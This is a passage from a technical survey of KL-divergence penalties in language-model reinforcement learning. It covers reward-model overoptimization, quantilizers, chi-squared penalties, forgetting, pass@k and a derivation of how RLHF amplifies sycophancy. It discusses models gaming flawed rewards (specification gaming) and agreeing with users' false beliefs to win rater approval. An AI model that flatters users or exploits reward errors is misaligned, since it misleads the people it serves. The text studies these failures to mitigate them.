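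Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the curve relating divergence to true score didn't change. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping the run early would have. It also widened the gap between the smaller reward model's score and the true score at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also already limits how far each update moves from a recent copy of the policy.

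If the result holds more widely, a developer could get the same protection without the penalty by watching the true score and stopping training early, and would probably keep many of the same flaws if training stopped at the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues compared scores, and two policies with the same score and divergence may still differ in which habits they have kept.

The KL anchor built into DPO doesn't prevent the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true score.

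### Capping the ratio

If closeness in KL permits too much, a developer could limit the ratio π/π_ref itself with a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the reference's probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.1, it therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference, even if nobody has defined the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

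*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of what the reward leaves out. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −k under the reference, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee in that setting. If the reward can also be too low by any amount, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

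Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three, but clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task the guarantee covered. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

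Taylor's guarantee also weakens when choices repeat. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive steps at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. And as MIRI stresses, the guarantee depends on that distribution. If a model that imitates people gives too much probability to something they would never do, quantilizing can multiply that error by up to 1/q.

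### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty is a compromise between KL and a hard cap. The divergence is

χ²(π || π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability under the reference model, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. An answer that has become 10,000 times as likely adds 9.2 times its new probability to the KL average and 10,000 times its new probability to the chi-squared average.

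A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a largest probability ratio of 10. A developer might enforce only one of these figures as a limit on another policy.

| Limit enforced | Highest share for a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|
| KL of 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 0.3% |
| Ratio of 10 | 0.001% |

A chi-squared penalty would also prevent the failure in the heavy-tailed example. As the policy shifted probability to rarer answers, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence would rise from about 100,000 to 100 million. The average error can't shift by more than the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound protects against any error with finite variance, but some heavy-tailed errors don't have finite variance.

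Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. Suppose the training reward has correlation r with the true reward on the reference's behaviour. Measure both in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The square root is the most that the part of the training reward uncorrelated with the true reward could have added to the measured gain. With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is below zero, so the true reward may not have risen at all.

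Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by replacing the logarithm of the policy-to-reference probability ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. At the optimum, no answer becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference, up to a constant factor, where R is the range of the reward. At β = 0.1 and R = 1 that is 11, compared with 22,026 under KL alone, though the two βs multiply different divergences and aren't strictly comparable. They also prove that the amount of preference data needed depends on how well the reference covers the target policy. For ordinary DPO, it can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. Their guarantee addresses errors from limited data, so more data won't correct the problem if raters consistently prefer flattery.

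In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. An ordinary penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same situation. The researchers also tried comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, because small changes in actions can add up. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, for a simulated insulin controller and for a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model.

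| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | Same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

An anchor on actions kept the insulin controller from disaster but allowed no improvement. For the chatbot, the ordinary KL penalty provided most of the benefit that any anchor could, and chi-squared added only 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs. This counts against the sceptics, since at a well-chosen strength the penalty they call weak let training improve the chatbot instead of ruining it. But the researchers chose that strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do, and chi-squared worked over a wider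 range of strengths.

Stronger anchors also limit useful changes. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can solve it at most 1% of the time. Reasoning training often aims for far larger gains, and many developers working on it have weakened their anchors.

### Recipes with and without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe for training models to reason at length, removes the KL term. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because such models move far from their starting point anyway, but a large shift could equally be a reason for restraint. A better justification is that DAPO scores answers by checking them against known solutions, which leaves no learned reward model to exploit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) still warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent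 or irrelevant text.

Several 2026 recipes also omit the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the reference model because it didn't fit in the memory of two processors alongside the policy. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, has a KL term in its formula but sets its coefficient β to zero, and uses clipping to limit how far each update can move the policy. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) trains software-engineering agents with an existing recipe for the Qwen3 models that has no KL penalty.

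Other recipes keep a small KL penalty. *PAIR* (2026), a reward method for agents that work over many turns, uses β = 0.01 as a "light anchor". *APEX-Searcher* (2026), which trains a model to plan searches, uses the same value to keep the model from diverging from the reference. These are mostly small open projects, so they are weak evidence about practice at the largest developers, but they suggest that the choice often depends on habit or hardware.

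Direct comparisons mostly find that the penalty makes little difference. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that removing it barely changed the final scores and slightly slowed convergence, though the final recipe kept it. But the whole reinforcement learning stage raised the average score by only 0.86 points, so an anchor had little change to restrain. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also found no noticeable effect, but measured it by success on the training problems, which wouldn't show damage to other abilities.

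*Where to Look* (2026) is an exception. It trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. The supervised model succeeded 24.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the success rate was 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, and the model with the weaker penalty was also worse at judging when to stop. The stronger penalty limited the damage, but the success rate still fell by about two-fifths.

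*Target Policy Optimization* reports a more dramatic failure, in which GRPO's error rose during training when rewards came only at the end of a task and there was no KL term. But the KL term in these experiments tied the policy to a recent copy of itself, and the models were trained from scratch, so the result concerns stability, not whether a penalty preserves an earlier model's habits.

Setting β to zero differs, at least in theory, from making it very small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, even a tiny β makes the reference's mix of correct answers the optimal one. With β at zero, the course of training determines the mix. Training still starts from the reference, though, and clipping, low learning rates and early stopping all limit how far the model moves from it. A model trained without a KL penalty may therefore stay closer to the reference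 than one trained for longer with a weak penalty.

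## Whether staying close preserves capabilities

A model can lose old skills while it learns a new one, which researchers call forgetting. Defenders of the KL penalty expect a policy that stays close to its reference to forget little. Experiments mostly support a link between staying close and forgetting less. There is less evidence that the penalty keeps a policy close, because models trained with reinforcement learning often forget little without it.

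### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulation. Reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, stronger models supplied the worked answers in mathematics and chemistry, and another robot controller supplied successful attempts at the can task.

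Six unrelated benchmarks were used to measure forgetting in the language models: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). The robot was tested on opening and closing drawers. Because one badly tuned run could make a method look worse than it is, dozens of models were trained with each method, and the methods were compared on their best trade-offs between new and old skills.

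Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the old scores nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a steep drop on other tasks. On chemistry, fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the one with 3 billion.

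### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. They built a toy task that needed little enough computation to repeat hundreds of times. A small network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothing. The researchers trained it further on digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost.

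The best predictor of forgetting was the forward divergence, KL(π_ref || π), averaged over inputs from the new task. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

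The reverse divergence, which the usual penalty controls, did almost as well. Neither measurement needs data from the old tasks, which helps because nobody can list everything a language model can do. In the language-model experiments, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

A correlation like this could arise because longer or more aggressive training increases both divergence and forgetting. The toy task allowed a better test. The original network spread its guesses over the five digits of the right parity. One fine-tuning dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A network that always answers 0 has a reverse KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, from a uniform spread over five digits. The researchers then took labels from the distribution that was closest to the original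 network's guesses while always being correct. Fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it trains toward, and fine-tuning can match it with the right data.

Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it trains on samples from the current policy. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether they trained on such samples and whether they learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. Both methods that used the policy's own samples caused little forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made no clear difference.

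They also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point. That policy keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. The proof assumes that each update moves all or nearly all the way to its immediate target, and that the family of possible policies has a shape that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary small updates can change those proportions, as in the four-answer example.

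None of the language-model or robot runs used a KL penalty, and in the toy task one of the five training methods did, with a coefficient of 0.1. The results therefore show that low divergence is associated with retention, but not that adding a penalty causes it. They also give some reason to doubt that a penalty is necessary.

### Switching the penalty off

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After each run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety questions.

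GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and GRPO without one gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama was trained on instruction following. Forgetting was low in most of the penalised runs, but the penalty contributed little to this.

The difference from fine-tuning was very large. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when fine-tuned on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and when trained using GRPO with the KL penalty. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

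| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After fine-tuning on Countdown, the same model's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning it was 42.0%.

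Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Forgetting also did not always rise with divergence. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, its divergence was 39 and it lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with a divergence of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers.

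Much of the disagreement comes from combining tasks. The correlation covers 18 runs of two small models, and fine-tuning on Countdown produced divergences more than ten times as large as fine-tuning on the other tasks, with broadly similar losses of capability. Within each task, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Each of these correlations uses only six runs and mostly reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that divergence is useful for comparing methods on one task, but that no fixed number of nats is safe on every task. The smallest Llama model lost nothing at a divergence of 71 after reinforcement learning on Countdown, but lost 26 points at 61 after fine-tuning on instruction following.

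Another result, from Chen and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the toy experiment. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, sampled before training began. This is close to training on the constructed digit labels, because discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution nearest to the model. It should have caused very little forgetting, but it caused far more than reinforcement learning. The models also moved much further from their starting point, which is consistent with the link between divergence and forgetting, but means that the choice of training data did not keep them close. With only five sampled answers per prompt and two passes through the data, the models may have overfit to those answers.

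Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on new answers sampled from the model at the start of each pass. These models did as well as or better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on the new task, with little or no forgetting. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by sampling from the model occasionally instead of at every step.

### A theory with two clusters of answers

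These findings seem to conflict with the textbook account of KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises a forward divergence, which should make the policy cover all the answers, and reinforcement learning minimises a reverse one, which should make it settle on a few. Chen and colleagues explained this with a simulation in which one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy was a single curve, minimising the forward divergence preserved slightly more of the old knowledge. When the policy started with two curves, as a model with many skills presumably does, minimising the reverse divergence moved one curve to the new task and left the other almost intact. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the policy already did.

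Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the share of the policy's answers in the old cluster. If the two clusters don't overlap, and p_new is the distribution of the new training data, the fine-tuning objective is

KL(p_new || π) = log( 1/(1 − w) ) + KL(p_new || π_new),

where π_new is the policy's own version of the new cluster. The first term grows with w, so the best value of w is zero even if the policy already models both clusters perfectly. At w = 0.75, the old cluster adds about 1.4 nats to the loss, and training can remove that only by giving up the old answers. Mixing old examples into the data prevents the collapse: if they make up a tenth of the data, the old cluster keeps a tenth of the probability.

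In one model of reinforcement learning, the policy minimises the reverse KL divergence from a target that contains both the old and new clusters, so it keeps the old cluster in the same proportion as the target. The old cluster's centre may still shift slightly, but the force moving it shrinks exponentially as the clusters move apart.

This comparison favours reinforcement learning from the start, because its target includes the old answers and the fine-tuning data do not. With a KL penalty, the old answers are in the target because they come from the reference model, but the reward changes their weights. If new answers earn 1 and old ones earn 0 on the same prompt, then at β = 0.05 the odds of an old answer are about 485 million times lower in the target than in the reference. In practice, forgetting mostly happens on other prompts, where the reward is never used to compare old answers with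 new ones. The theory doesn't cover how training on one prompt affects another.

Anchor strength matters more for some training methods. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analysed TTT-Discover, whose objective strongly favours the highest-scoring answers. A model trained with it keeps the old cluster only if the KL anchor is strong enough. Otherwise, the model can put all its probability on the cluster with the higher reward.

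### The cost in correct answers

A penalty on the whole policy holds on to wrong answers too. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by splitting the divergence into parts. Let c be the reference's success rate on a prompt and s the policy's. Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution over correct answers alone and π⁻ for its distribution over wrong ones. For the usual penalty, the split is

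KL(π || π_ref) = [ s log(s/c) + (1 − s) log( (1 − s)/(1 − c) ) ] + s KL(π⁺ || π_ref⁺) + (1 − s) KL(π⁻ || π_ref⁻).

The term in square brackets penalises any change in the success rate, including an improvement. The next term helps preserve the mix of correct answers, which a developer wants to keep, and the last term does the same for the mix of wrong answers, which has no obvious value.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy keeps both mixes exactly as they were, and its success rate satisfies

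s/(1 − s) = [ c/(1 − c) ] × exp(1/β).

This is the odds formula applied to correct and wrong answers as groups, so s is always below 100% if the reference makes any mistakes. With a forward-KL penalty the optimum is instead

s = ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βc ) ) / 2.

For a reference that answers correctly 30% of the time, the ideal success rates are as follows.

| β | Usual (reverse) penalty | Forward penalty |
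|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93.2% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 99.93% |

The gap is serious at large β. With the usual penalty, it is negligible at the β values normal in reasoning work. With the forward penalty, it shrinks only in proportion to β, and nearly 7% of answers are still wrong at β = 0.1, because the policy incurs a large penalty if it makes any of the reference's common mistakes very rare.

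### Protecting only the correct answers

The proposed remedy, CoKL, penalises only KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺), the divergence between the reference's and the policy's distributions over correct answers. The policy can then move all its probability from wrong answers to correct ones without penalty, as long as it keeps the reference's relative probabilities among the correct answers. At the ideal optimum, the policy always answers correctly.

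The reference model first answers a set of prompts, and a program stores the answers that pass a check. During training, one part of the loss makes the stored answers more likely, while a second part makes the policy's own correct answers to the same prompts less likely by an offsetting amount. This keeps the penalty by itself from raising the success rate.

The researchers tested CoKL on three Qwen3 models that had learned mathematics and were then trained on general chat. The table shows their results on a relative scale. For mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty, so 70 means the penalty prevented 70% of the forgetting. For chat, 100 is the improvement without a penalty.

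| Penalty | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

For the two smaller models, these figures are direct evidence that a penalty can reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues mostly did not find this effect, perhaps because the tasks differed. Moving from mathematics to chat with a learned reward model probably disturbs old skills more than training on a puzzle with a checkable answer does.

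On this scale, the largest model forgot more than four times as much with the usual reverse KL penalty as with no penalty. The scale can exaggerate modest differences because it divides by the amount of forgetting without a penalty, which may be small. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a KL penalty can only help retention.

CoKL had the best combined score for every model, but it led the next-best method by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. All three forward methods did far better than the reverse one on the larger models. When the researchers removed the part of CoKL that trains on stored correct answers, the 1.7B model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4. When they removed the correction instead, the score was still 73. So most of the protection came from rehearsing stored answers, and the correction mainly helped the models learn chat. This rehearsal needs a way to check answers,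 so it can't protect skills that nobody has thought to test.

### Whether training finds new solutions

A policy that stays close to its reference may also fail to learn anything the reference couldn't already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, while the base model scores about 92%.

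Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

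Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one benchmark. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it answered, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Programming problems are harder to pass by luck because the code has to satisfy every test. The researchers conclude that this training mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, but they found that imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

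The KL penalty can't be the whole reason, because a base model also overtook a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL term. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty, can only reward answers that appear in its samples.

*The Invisible Leash* gives a theorem with a similar conclusion, which *SAGE* restates. If a correct answer is too rare under the reference for training to sample it, the trained policy will not make it common. The number of samples matters as much as the penalty, since a β small enough to let a rare answer become common doesn't help if training never samples that answer.

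The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between problems. Success on easier problems could make the solution to a harder one common enough to sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this more optimistic view. The 48 questions that ProRL newly solved in Wu and colleagues' comparison are some evidence for it, although the earlier model might have solved a few of them with more attempts, and ProRL failed on 175 others that the earlier model had solved. Longer training therefore probably finds some new solutions. Yue and colleagues' results come from shorter runs on models from 2025 or earlier, and they don't establish a permanent limit on the method.

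### Other ways to keep more solutions

Li and colleagues attribute part of this loss to reverse KL. In their experiments, models trained with reverse KL or with no KL term still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with reverse KL did worse than those trained with no KL term.

An alternative, DPH-RL, starts by sampling several answers to each training problem from the initial model. On problems the model nearly always solves, it applies either a forward-KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which compares the policy's and the initial model's distributions with their average. It applies no penalty on the remaining problems, so the policy is free to explore there. DPH-RL estimates either penalty from stored correct answers, without running the reference model during training. With forward KL, this amounts to fine-tuning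 on the model's own earlier solutions.

Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL scores higher than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, with both one attempt and many, and better preserves performance on other tasks. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their results are consistent with the finding that fine-tuning causes forgetting, because fine-tuning on a new task uses a forward divergence to cover new data, whereas DPH-RL uses one to cover what the model already does.

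SAGE keeps the reverse KL divergence but multiplies π_ref by a guide function q, so the optimal policy is proportional to q(x,y) π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). In the most successful version, q is larger where the policy is very uncertain about the next token. High uncertainty doesn't indicate which token is right, so q can also make wrong answers more likely, and the reward has to correct for this.

The table gives average results on three mathematics benchmarks for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

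| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered both test scores, which suggests that the model overfitted the training problems. SAGE did best on average, but the differences are small. The benchmarks contain 234 problems in total, and scores on individual benchmarks often varied by several points between runs. Proof by contradiction, a more specific sign of new behaviour, appeared in 3.3% of correct solutions to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, up from 0.8% with ordinary GRPO. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search.

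*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports that accuracy eventually fell abruptly during long training, including in runs with a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. It also proves that neither penalty can stop a policy from settling on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

In the theorem, each strategy has a single fixed reward. Suppose one method of solving a problem works 95% of the time and another 90%, and the reference model uses both equally. If the methods are given fixed rewards of 0.95 and 0.90, the KL optimum at β = 0.001 favours the first by a factor of e⁵⁰. But if the policy can learn to avoid the failed attempts within each method, the ordinary KL optimum discards those attempts and keeps the methods at a ratio of 95 to 90. The theorem is therefore most relevant when a network can more easily change how often it uses a method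 than improve how well it carries the method out.

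## Whether sycophancy comes from the reference or from the reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. A trained model can inherit it from the reference or learn it from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for how much the reward adds or removes. The reference's contribution has to be measured, and findings from open models differ, partly because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours.

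### How training changes a trait's frequency

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer to a given prompt has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. For sycophancy, the trait is endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. The tilted distribution gives answer y the probability π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so after ideal training the trait's frequency is

E_{π_opt}[g] = E_{π_ref}[ g exp(r/β) ] / Z.

Subtracting the trait's frequency under the reference gives

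E_{π_opt}[g] − E_{π_ref}[g] = ( E_{π_ref}[ g exp(r/β) ] − E_{π_ref}[g] × Z ) / Z.

Z is the reference's average of exp(r/β). The bracket is therefore the average of a product minus the product of two averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

E_{π_opt}[g] − E_{π_ref}[g] = Cov_{π_ref}( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z.

This is exact at every β, and it also holds for traits that come in degrees. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their version has exp(βr).)

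For a yes-or-no trait, let p be its frequency under the reference, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the trait, and m₀ the average over the rest. The change is then

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

A trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it, and less common if their average is lower. If the trait is statistically independent of the reward, as British spelling might be, the two averages are equal and the trait is as frequent as it was in the reference, whatever β is.

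The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference shows the trait half the time. If m₁ is twice m₀, a trait in 50% of the reference's answers rises to 67%, but a trait in 99% of them rises only to 99.5%, and a trait in 1% only to 2%. Shapira and colleagues infer that training has little to amplify when the reference is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This holds only when m₁ and m₀ are fairly close. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, m₁ can be 22,026 times m₀, which would raise a trait from 1% of answers to more than 99%.

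In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, agreement has a p of 0.4 and a weight of 2.72, and the other three answers have an average weight of 6.16. Z is 4.78, so agreement changes by 0.24 × (2.72 − 6.16)/4.78, or −0.17, from 40% to the 23% in the original table. In the earlier version where the labellers like flattery, agreement has a weight of 7.39, the other answers average 2.27, and Z is 4.32, so agreement rises by 0.28, to 68%.

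When β is large, the change is close to Cov(g, r)/β, so its sign depends on which group has the higher average reward. With the original rewards, gibberish lowers the average for the three other answers to 0.5, the same as the reward for agreement, so the approximation predicts no change. It is nearly right at β = 5, where agreement falls only to 39%, and badly wrong at β = 0.5.

Whether agreement rises or falls can even depend on β. If the reference gave gibberish 20% of the time and the two corrections 40% between them, agreement would rise to 42% at β = 5 but fall to 27% at β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals can happen because a smaller β gives more weight to each group's highest-scoring answers. A few flattering answers with extremely high scores could therefore make agreement more common under a loose anchor, even if the reward model gives agreement lower scores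 on average.

### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

A reward model can learn to score agreeing answers above correcting ones, or the reverse, only from people's choices between the two. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices and data are unlimited, the gap in average reward between the two groups equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer in such pairs.

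Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps dangerous medical advice, wins once in 10,000 comparisons. People then choose agreement in 63% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.16, so light training makes agreement rarer.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is especially likely to share the prompt's mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this, although the experiment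 would be fairly cheap.

### Testing the prediction on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

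The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of selection. They applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers from a supervised Llama 3 model. The exact change in a trait is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g is the trait's value in an answer and U is the share of the model's answers whose reward is no higher than that answer's. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised one.

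Part of the selection result is almost inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that a different model wrote under instructions, so the experiment shows that the gap carries over to ordinary answers. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and the researchers didn't control for length or an encouraging tone. Even if the figure is right, correction earned a higher reward on most prompts, so whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of each gap. The comparison with reinforcement learning involves only one pair of models.

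### A penalty that stops at the reference's level

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that prevents sycophancy from growing. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). The trait stops growing when m₁ and m₀ are equal, which requires

λ = β log( m₁ / m₀ ),

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum, so other effects of the reward are disturbed as little as possible.

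In the flattery version of the example, λ is 0.5 × log(7.39/2.27), or 0.59, and the correction lowers agreement from 68% to the reference's own rate of 40%, but no further. Lowering it to 1% would require a penalty of about 2.7. With the original, accurate rewards, λ is zero and agreement stays at 23%, so the correction doesn't interfere when the reward is already reducing the flaw.

The correction needs a program that can identify which of the user's beliefs are false and detect agreement with them, even when an answer only implies it. Training would tend to exploit that program's mistakes. A separate λ for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single average penalty, which would still let agreement rise on some prompts if it fell on others. They didn't test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement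 reduced sycophancy when a program selected the best of several answers.

### Sycophancy before preference training

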